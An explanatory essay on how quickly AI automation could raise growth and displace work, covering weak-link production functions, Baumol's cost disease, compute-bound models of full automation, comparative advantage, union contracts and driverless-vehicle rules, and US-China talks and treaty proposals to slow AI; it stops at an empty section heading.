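Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes how the economist Charles Jones uses the 1986 *Challenger* accident as an example of a weak link. The space shuttle broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and the thousands of parts that worked could not make up for it. Jones also points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, since much of the work still happens at human speed.

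Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, express this idea as a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces given how much of each task it does. Leaving out general technical progress, it is

Y = (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ < 0.

Y is output and Xᵢ is the amount of task i. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how readily an economy replaces one task with another when their relative prices change. Suppose the price of nursing doubles relative to accounting. If the elasticity is one half, people use only about 29% less nursing relative to accounting, because an accountant is a poor replacement for a nurse. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited amounts of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others.

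With an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Xᵢ).

Average speed on a journey follows the same rule. If a trip has ten one-hour legs and nine become instantaneous, the trip takes one hour instead of ten, and no further change to those nine legs can shorten it.

Suppose that all tasks have equal weight and workers divide their time evenly among them, so that every Xᵢ is 1 and output is 1. Machines then do 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantities for free, so 1/Xᵢ falls to zero for those tasks. If workers don't change how they divide their time, the average of 1/Xᵢ falls to 0.1 and output rises to 10. If they spend all their time on the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour, so the average falls to 0.01 and output rises to 100.

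| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay where they were | Output if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain from automation comes near the end of the process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Software makes up roughly 2% of American output, so by this formula unlimited free software would raise output by only 2% to 4%. But this estimate treats software as a single task. AI that can write any program can also automate accounting or drug design, and the gains from each of those count separately.

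There is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below 1. A computer chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but according to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, making 90% of tasks free raises output about 27-fold, instead of a hundredfold, when workers move to the remaining tasks.

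### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones become more expensive and take up more of it, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a factory worker makes one chair an hour and a carer provides one hour of care, so an hour of care costs the same as a chair. If machines let the factory worker make ten chairs an hour, an hour of care will cost as much as ten chairs, because carers who earned less would leave for the factory. If people used to spend half their income on each and the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, they will now spend about three-quarters of it on care.

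Care has become more expensive only relative to chairs, and people can afford more of both. The "cost disease" is that further progress in making chairs now matters much less.

Aghion and colleagues suppose that each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. If the fraction is 5%, machines do 92% of tasks after 50 years and 99.4% after a century. In one of their simulations, workers still receive about two-thirds of all income in the long run because the automated tasks have become so cheap, but this result depends on automation never being complete.

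Baumol's effect also makes it more expensive for a state to protect human jobs. In the earlier example of rival states, the state that kept people in a fifth of its economy multiplied its output by 5.7 over 20 years, but that calculation simply added the output of the human and automated parts. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, output grows only 3.9 times, and matching the leader's military budget takes about 5% of output instead of 3.6%. Many states have spent that larger share on their militaries.

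Inventors can sometimes get around a weak link by creating a substitute for the product it limits. The usual example of Baumol's disease is a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. But a recording lets millions of people hear one performance, and most listeners accept recordings in place of most concerts.

### The reward for automating the last tasks

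The bottleneck that holds back output also raises the pay of people who work in it. In the example where 90% of tasks become free, an hour of labour in the remaining tasks produces a hundred times as much as before, so a wage of $20 an hour rises to the equivalent of $2,000. The wage in those tasks is the same whether or not other workers move into them, but the number of people who earn it is not. Everyone earns it if all the other workers move, while only a tenth of the workforce does if they cannot, and the rest earn nothing because they compete with free machines.

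If wages reached $2,000 an hour, employers would pay a great deal for a machine that did the work. The robot that now costs five times as much as a welder would be a bargain, provided its price had not risen as fast as wages. Automating half of the remaining tasks would quadruple output again. Investors seeking the highest return would therefore concentrate on automating the tasks that people still do, so high pay for bottleneck tasks is a poor guarantee that people will keep doing them.

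Jones and Tonetti build this incentive into a model of growth in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output. They estimate that only 13% of American productivity growth since 1950 would have occurred if machines had taken on no new tasks. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, so the historical estimate is less certain than its precision suggests.

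Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, because automation could come earlier than Jones considers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Past data cannot settle this disagreement, since no earlier machine could learn new office tasks as readily as current AI does. But the two sides disagree mostly about timing, since even in Jones and Tonetti's work, weak links slow automation without permanently stopping it.

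### Restrepo's economy of abundant computing

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines what happens once machines can do everything. Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, assumes that each task takes a finite amount of compute and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. Compute here means computing power and, for physical work, the energy to run machines.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, because output cannot keep rising unless the economy does more of this work or the work's value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, science, and national defence. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo's suggested examples are the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. Judges are a debatable example, because slow courts could delay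 new power stations.

The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose only people delivered food while machines did everything else. As compute grew, machines would produce more of everything else while the number of deliveries stayed the same, until one more delivery was worth far more than the compute needed to make it. Automating deliveries would then be the best use of that compute. The value of another live theatre performance may never rise that far, so theatre could remain work done only by people.

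In the production function with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, every task is a bottleneck, so Restrepo's result implies that the economy automates all of them. Bottlenecks are usually a reason to expect slow automation, but if machines can do every task at a finite cost, they are also a reason to expect every task to be automated eventually.

People can still earn money in this economy because their work saves compute. Suppose a machine needs 20 units of compute to do an hour of a nurse's work, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. The nurse's hour is then worth $40, and no employer will pay more, since the machine could do the same work for that amount. If compute later grows tenfold, total output grows about tenfold, but the nurse still earns $40. Supplementary work left entirely to people pays less than the value of the compute needed to automate it,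 since employers would otherwise automate it.

Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero even if nobody takes a pay cut. If total wages stay at $60 trillion while world output grows from $120 trillion to $6,000 trillion, labour's share falls from 50% to 1%.

Building enough computing power to automate everything could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. If that total doubled every year, computers would take about 16 to 23 years from 2023 to match eight billion brains. The comparison is very rough, because an AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

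### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they would not accept less outside it. The argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. A farming community that wanted to live without AI would still need land, and a data centre operator might outbid it. So Barnett's forecast that wages will probably fall below subsistence within a century is compatible with Restrepo's framework only if something like land or energy stays scarce.

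Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from machines, so moving from partial to full automation could still make them worse off. They also doubt that workers would receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

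The transition can hurt individual workers even if workers as a group gain. When compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and pay changes smoothly. But if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate the last human task in an occupation. Its workers then lose the high pay they earned as the bottleneck, and their wage drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

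### Where the assumptions could fail

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that Restrepo's conclusion would change if even one essential physical task could not be automated with any amount of compute, because people would remain necessary. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills easy for people, like walking over rough ground, are often hard for machines. But the human body does such tasks using very little energy, so it is difficult to defend the assumption that no amount of compute would be enough. It is more plausible that a task would require a finite amount of compute that no economy could supply, which would have the same effect if the supply of compute stopped growing.

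Growth in computing power per dollar might slow. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. However, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, so a slowdown in chips alone would probably not halt automation.

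*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a different objection, that checking machines' work will remain a human bottleneck. If firms deploy AI agents faster than people can verify what they do, the output may look impressive but be partly worthless or harmful. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of medical or financial decisions today. But the limit would be permanent only if machines never became trustworthy enough to check one another, or if somebody always insisted on a human who could take the blame.

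### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to keep working even if machines are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo set out this principle in the early nineteenth century. It says that each producer should specialise in what it gives up least to make. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 20 complaints, while a person can draft one contract or answer one complaint. The AI gives up five contracts for each complaint it answers, while the person gives up only one, so the person should answer complaints.

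*In the AI Economy, There Will Be Zero Percent Unemployment* (Mayne, 2024) relies on this principle. Mayne, who used to work for OpenAI, argues that a growing economy will never have enough computers and robots, so it will always need people. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI ran so short of computers that it had to serve customers with machines meant for training new models. Mayne also notes that during the Second World War, when American unemployment fell to 0.8%, the Manhattan Project recruited clerical staff to do calculations.

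Mayne wrote more than a year before Restrepo's paper, and both argue that scarce computing keeps human work useful, but they differ on what that work will pay. In the example, a person who answers a complaint saves the AI three minutes. Those minutes are worth $10 if an hour of the AI costs $200, but only $1 if the price falls to $20. If a desk and supervision cost the employer $2 an hour, hiring the person would lose money even at a wage of zero. Comparative advantage did not save most working horses, because an engine did the work for less than it cost to keep them.

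The principle also does not reserve any task for people. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their prices. With enough compute, the AI would answer complaints too, alongside any people still doing so. Electronic computers, for example, later completely took over the kind of calculations done for the Manhattan Project. Mayne's conclusion that anyone who wants a job in 2074 will have one therefore holds only if computing stays scarce and expensive enough for a person to live on the computing costs they save.

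### Paying for a person

Customers sometimes prefer a human even when a machine does the job just as well. Economic Innovation Group's *A Reason for Optimism in a New Age of Automation* (2026), an interview with the economist Adam Ozimek, discusses jobs that technology could have eliminated long ago but survive because of this preference. Mayne cites Apple, which opened staffed shops when experts thought retail was moving online.

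Some of the best evidence of lasting demand for human work comes from performance. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2024 two people still played for a prize fund of $2.5 million. Broadway theatres took about $1.89 billion from 14.7 million admissions in the 2024–25 season. That is roughly $129 per admission, far more than a month's subscription to filmed drama costs. Theatregoers also pay for the spectacle and the evening out, so the difference is not entirely a premium for human actors.

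The evidence from restaurants is more mixed. American diners routinely tip 15% to 20% for table service. The Automat chain, which sold food through coin-operated windows from 1902, closed its last restaurant in 1991 without having replaced waiters. But fast-food counters serve millions of meals a day without table service, which suggests that many customers give up human attention when the alternative is cheap enough.

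Restrepo expects this to happen in care as well. An AI therapist could be tireless, available at any hour and more effective than any person, and few parents would refuse a sick child the best diagnosis because a machine made it. Restrepo therefore treats the human touch as something that enough compute can make up for. This is convincing where the customer mainly wants a result, such as a cure. Thompson and colleagues reply that the argument fails for sport, where human struggle is the product. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds could not enter an Olympic final. Friendship and some kinds of care may be similar, since a lonely patient may want to matter to another person.

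Competition can protect such work while customers value it, as at Klarna, but how many people the work could support depends on who pays. *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes people who sell services to one another but spend part of their earnings on goods made by machines. That money leaves the human economy unless the owners of machines replace it with new spending. If owners always spend a fifth of their growing incomes on human services, pay for those services can grow with the economy and labour's share of income need not vanish, but if they buy a fixed number of concerts and massages at a fixed price, labour's share shrinks towards zero. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people spend more on health, education and entertainment as they get richer, but much of that spending buys results that machines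 might provide.

One reader, commenting on Ozimek's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, expects richer customers to pay for human workers while AI becomes the default for everyone else. Human work would then survive, but perhaps for only a small number of customers.

### Why no laboratory result would end work at once

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that most obstacles to automation lie outside AI laboratories. His *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can maintain and take responsibility for. Writing code was about a third of the work. If it became instantaneous and the other two-thirds took as long as before, an engineer could finish only 1.5 times as many projects.

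Unreliability is another obstacle. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is very useful if it always succeeds on the same 70%, because a firm can assign it those tasks and keep people for the rest. If it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan and colleagues found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

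Narayanan applies this to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better successor. Even if a company achieved it next year, hospitals would still have to connect the AI to their records, regulators would have to change their rules, and a new drug could need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. So no single breakthrough would put everyone out of work, and a country that made the breakthrough first would not automatically gain the economic rewards. That weakens the economic motive for racing, though a government may still want a lead in weapons or research.

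The employment record gives this some support. The number of radiologists has grown since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that they would soon be almost extinct. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. The number of telephone operators also rose at first, but the occupation later disappeared.

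Narayanan's doubts about creativity have weakened since July, now that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved open problems in physics. The argument about obstacles outside the laboratory does not depend on those doubts, but better AI could shorten some of the delays, for example by preparing regulatory applications. Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stop improving. Workers would have time to adapt, but nothing in the argument implies that automation will stop before it reaches their jobs.

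### Pace or endpoint

| Limit | What it bounds | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links | The pace, unless machines can never do some essential task | Affordable machines for the last tasks |
| Scarce compute | The pace, or the endpoint if growth in compute stops for good | More chips and energy, or better algorithms |
| Human verification | Probably only the pace | Machines that people trust to check one another |
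| Supplementary work | Possibly the endpoint | Compute so cheap that automating this work is worthwhile |
| Comparative advantage | Neither, since it affects what people can earn | Compute cheaper than a worker's upkeep |
| Preference for people | The endpoint in some services | A change in what customers want |
| Obstacles outside the laboratory | The pace | Time, new rules and AI that helps with integration |

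A lasting preference for human workers is the strongest reason to doubt full automation in the strict sense, because even one service still done by people would rule it out. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that machines will do virtually all jobs. Professional athletes and actors are a tiny part of the workforce, so services where customers prefer people would employ a large share of it only if care also remained largely human.

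## Laws, unions and agreements that hold automation back

A law, union contract or treaty can require that a person do a job even when customers would accept a machine. How long the requirement lasts depends largely on whether it covers everyone who competes for the same customers. If it covers only some of them, the others can automate, charge less and take their customers.

### Leakage

Leakage is the movement of production or investment to places that a restraint does not cover. Economists use the word in climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steelmaking into another. They measure it as the increase elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. For example, a country might forbid its translation agencies to use AI, so that the agencies machine-translate 100 million fewer pages a year. If the country's customers then buy 80 million more machine-translated pages from foreign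 agencies, leakage is 80%, and the ban has saved human work on at most 20 million pages.

Rivals elsewhere cannot take over work that must be done locally, like the taxi rides in Wuhan, but they can take over translation, which can be done anywhere. Most goods fall between these cases because they can be shipped, but at a cost. If shipping a table costs $80 and a foreign factory saves $60 per table by automating, a local factory that keeps its workers can still compete, but not if the foreign factory saves $100. Distance therefore protects workers less as machines get cheaper.

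Customers can also switch to a different product. A city could require restaurants to employ human cooks, but residents might then buy more ready meals from an automated factory.

Governments can try to limit leakage at the border. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods. A similar charge on automation would be harder to run, because customs officers would have to know how much human labour went into a product such as a shirt, and much of AI's work crosses borders as data.

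### The dockworkers' contract

In October 2024 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days, and cargo piled up at 36 ports, according to Husch Blackwell's *Strike averted* (2025). Automation was the last issue to be settled. Six days before a second strike was due, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) reached a deal with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. Nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved it, and the contract runs until 30 September 2030.

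USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans "fully-automated" terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote-controlled cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers may use remote control for new cranes that stack containers in the yard, but an operator must be able to control how the cargo moves. Each of these cranes must have at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, so one person cannot oversee several of them.

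Employers can introduce most other technology once they agree on staffing with the union. If they disagree, local negotiators have 120 days to reach a deal and a joint committee has another 30, after which an arbitrator makes a final decision. The union can therefore delay such technology for about seven months, plus the length of the hearing, but cannot veto it.

An operator that breaks these rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about what 32 full-time dockworkers earn in basic wages at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so an operator that could replace a hundred of them would be willing to pay it. But if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work, and an idle terminal loses far more than $10,000 a day.

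The contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a terminal in Savannah cannot undercut one in Norfolk by automating. According to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, it applies to 24,000 container workers at 14 ports. It also protects union work when equipment is sold. A shipping line that sells the trailers used to carry containers must require the buyer to keep employing ILA members to repair them until the contract expires, and to impose the same condition on any later buyer.

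Importers can still use ports outside the contract, on the West Coast or in Canada and Mexico, but they are unlikely to do so for goods bound for New York. If unloading in Los Angeles saved $50 a container but the train across the country cost $1,500 more, the importer would pay $1,450 more overall. For a container bound for Chicago, the costs of shipping through either coast are closer, so a small difference in port charges might change which port an importer uses.

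The clearest evidence that cargo is diverted between ports comes from congestion and labour disputes. In August 2022, when West Coast ports were congested and importers feared a strike there, the port of New York and New Jersey overtook Los Angeles as the busiest container port in the United States. The West Coast union had accepted automation in 2008, while the East Coast contract already restricted it. Cargo was therefore moving to the coast with stricter limits on automation, because importers cared more about delays than about any savings from automation.

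Automated ports have also disappointed their owners. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) reports that automation cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but lowered productivity by 7% to 15%, when the industry had expected it to rise. Los Angeles and Long Beach, which have some of the most automated terminals in the United States, came close to last in the World Bank's ranking of 370 ports for 2021, although the pandemic had overwhelmed them that year. The East Coast's limits on automation have probably diverted little trade from its ports so far, but they would divert more if the machines improved.

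The contract also gives employers a stronger reason to automate when it expires, because it raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. If a machine could do the same work for $50 an hour, an employer would keep a worker who earns $39 but would save $13 an hour by replacing one who earns $63.

Shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading cargo by hand, and the dockworkers' union could not keep them out. Instead it won a royalty, which employers have paid since 1960 on cargo in containers that its members did not pack or unpack. The money still supplements dockworkers' wages.

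### Driverless taxis and trucks

A city can keep refusing driverless taxis fairly easily, because it loses no taxi business to other cities by doing so. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was operating in ten American cities by June 2026, but not in New York. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes its absence to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. In February, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to open the rest of the state to driverless taxis, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026).

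The pressure to reopen the question comes from the companies. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that a new Waymo-backed group, whose members include several former officials, began campaigning in September for driverless cars in New York State. Uber and Waymo had already spent more than $15 million lobbying state officials in the first half of the year, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026). But $12.7 million of this came from an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance, and the companies did not get everything they wanted.

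In Illinois, a bill on driverless vehicles was stalled in November while Waymo's cars were mapping Chicago, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). Lawmakers were considering a pilot programme, and rideshare drivers feared for their jobs.

States that have admitted driverless cars mostly regulate their safety. California will fine companies whose vehicles block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). In Texas, one Waymo car tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction in March, and another drove into flood water in April. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules Texas has since introduced. A good enough car can satisfy rules like these, so they stop protecting drivers' jobs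 once the cars are safe. New York's refusal to admit driverless cars, made on behalf of taxi drivers, would still apply as the cars improve, though voters may like it less as they see safe, cheap rides elsewhere.

In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so passengers in San Francisco could still take driverless taxis. City officials had objected to both companies' expansion, but state regulators had the authority to decide and overruled them.

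Freight jobs are harder for one state to protect. California long barred driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, while in Texas a company called Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. On the 1,400-mile trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, a Californian ban can preserve a driver's work for only about the last 230 miles. Even that protection has looked insecure. In 2023 and 2024 the legislature passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a person in every heavy driverless truck, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In April 2025 the state's motor vehicle department proposed lifting the ban.

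### When rivals can keep a bargain

No legislature or union can impose a rule on rival states, so an agreement between them has to be worth keeping for each state. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example are instead two states that agree to forgo some kind of automation, and each chooses every year whether to automate. Each earns 10 a year while both hold back (R, the reward) and 8 if both automate (P, the punishment). A state that automates alone earns 12 (T, the temptation). If one state cheats, the other automates permanently from the next year.

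Let δ be the value a state places on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, earning 10 next year is worth as much as earning 9 now. Keeping the agreement is then worth R ÷ (1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (12 − 10) ÷ (12 − 8) = 0.5.

A government that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. With δ at 0.9, those later losses are worth 18 today, so cheating leaves it much worse off. Cheating is more attractive to a government that expects to lose office soon or thinks the agreement will collapse anyway, because both expectations lower δ.

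This calculation assumes that each state notices cheating within a year. If states could never detect cheating, they would always gain by it. Verification helps by making retaliation more likely. The table shows how patient the states must be if they always detect cheating within a year, and how good inspection must be if δ is 0.9.

| Yearly payoff from cheating (T) | Lowest δ that sustains the agreement | Lowest yearly chance of detection, if δ is 0.9 |
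|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.91 | No chance is high enough |

Inspectors can miss most violations and still deter cheating if a state has little to gain from it. If the gain is large enough, even perfect inspection fails, because a state gains more from one year of cheating than it loses later. Inspection also fails if a year's head start in AI brings a lead that the other state can never close. Retaliation would then not hurt the cheating state, so it would have no reason to keep the agreement, however much it valued the future. A false alarm from inspectors could also end an agreement that both states were keeping.

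### Two treaties

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries promise never to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

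Refrigerator makers soon had substitutes for CFCs, and the chemical companies that had sold CFCs could sell the substitutes. Countries also had little reason to cheat. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country joined. To deal with leakage, the treaty banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

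Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, so secret production is eventually detected. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

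The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and nobody can detect a weapons laboratory by sampling the atmosphere. The Soviet Union hid its weapons programme in institutes that looked like civilian research centres, and Russia did not admit to it until 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. The treaty has survived partly because most countries have little use for biological weapons. The United States gave up its own in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Years of Soviet cheating brought no obvious advantage that would have forced other countries to follow.

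A treaty against automation would lack most of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. The substitute for an AI worker is a human worker, who costs more, and the temptation to cheat would grow as machines got cheaper. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre, as they can a nuclear plant, but they would struggle to tell which tasks its customers had automated. An agreement on how powerful AI may become is therefore more realistic than one on how employers may use it.

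### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit what either builds. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start an official dialogue, which ended a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks. Later that month the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the steps incremental and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

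Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

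Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

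If it lasted, the military agreement would reserve one important task for people, which is more than either government has promised for any civilian job. But neither side can easily check whether the other is complying. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision, and outsiders could not tell from the missile how much a person had contributed to it.

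MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries keep their talks modest by exchanging technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and leaving out export controls and anything resembling arms control. Such talks could build trust for a later agreement, but they do not reduce what either country would gain by automating first. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and that their disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved.

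### Plan A

A much more ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, the group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

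The plan addresses most of the conditions for a lasting agreement. It would begin with the two leading countries, then add every other country with a major AI programme or control of part of the chip supply chain, which would limit leakage. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check on the other governments. Kokotajlo argues that this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Laboratories would also have to publish their research methods, so a secret project would have less of a head start.

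To deter cheating, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres built under the agreement if it breaks down. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed and the data centres remained, the race would resume at a much faster pace. This condition lowers T, the payoff from cheating in the repeated game, because a country that broke the agreement would lose much of the equipment it needed to profit from doing so. It would work only if each country could make sure that the other's data centres were destroyed, even though trust between them had failed.

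In the scenario, AI progress pauses in the mid-2030s with systems that outperform top human experts. The economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting companies trade permits. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. About 60% of Americans aged 16 and over have jobs today, so if the 8% is measured the same way, seven out of eight jobs would be gone in little more than a decade. A citizens' dividend replaces the lost wages, and Kokotajlo expects people to be much better off materially but the social changes to be "bewildering and scary".

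Plan A's main aims are to prevent people from losing control of AI and to prevent a few leaders from gaining too much power through it. Saving these jobs is not one of its aims, although 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes mass job loss among the problems that Kokotajlo associates with a race to superintelligence. The plan limits how capable AI becomes and encourages its spread below that limit. Kokotajlo, who told Semafor "We're not exactly de-growthers," would even prefer AI companies to automate other jobs before their own.

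The 8% figure therefore suggests that slowing the most advanced AI would save few jobs unless the slowdown began much earlier. An AI that outperforms the best experts and costs less can replace most workers, however long its successor takes. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would, over about 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did, but the internet did not put most people out of work.

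The figure is weaker evidence that the loss of work is unavoidable. It comes from a scenario whose authors expect very rapid progress in AI and robots, and who chose to have people compensated rather than kept in work. Four annual doublings make an economy sixteen times as large, so the governments in the scenario could easily afford to keep human teachers or nurses. An agreement covering every major economy would also remove their best excuse for not doing so, since no important rival would be free to automate faster than the agreement allowed. The main difficulty is that stricter limits are harder to sustain. A country that has agreed to grow at 3% a year when it could double its output has far more to gain by cheating than one that has agreed only to double its output.

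Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese laboratories learn much from American ones, so slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. If that is right, foreign rivals undermine a restraint on one country less than its opponents claim, at least while that country leads. Chinese laboratories would undermine an American restraint more as they became better at making their own discoveries.

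### OpenAI's pauses and a lawsuit

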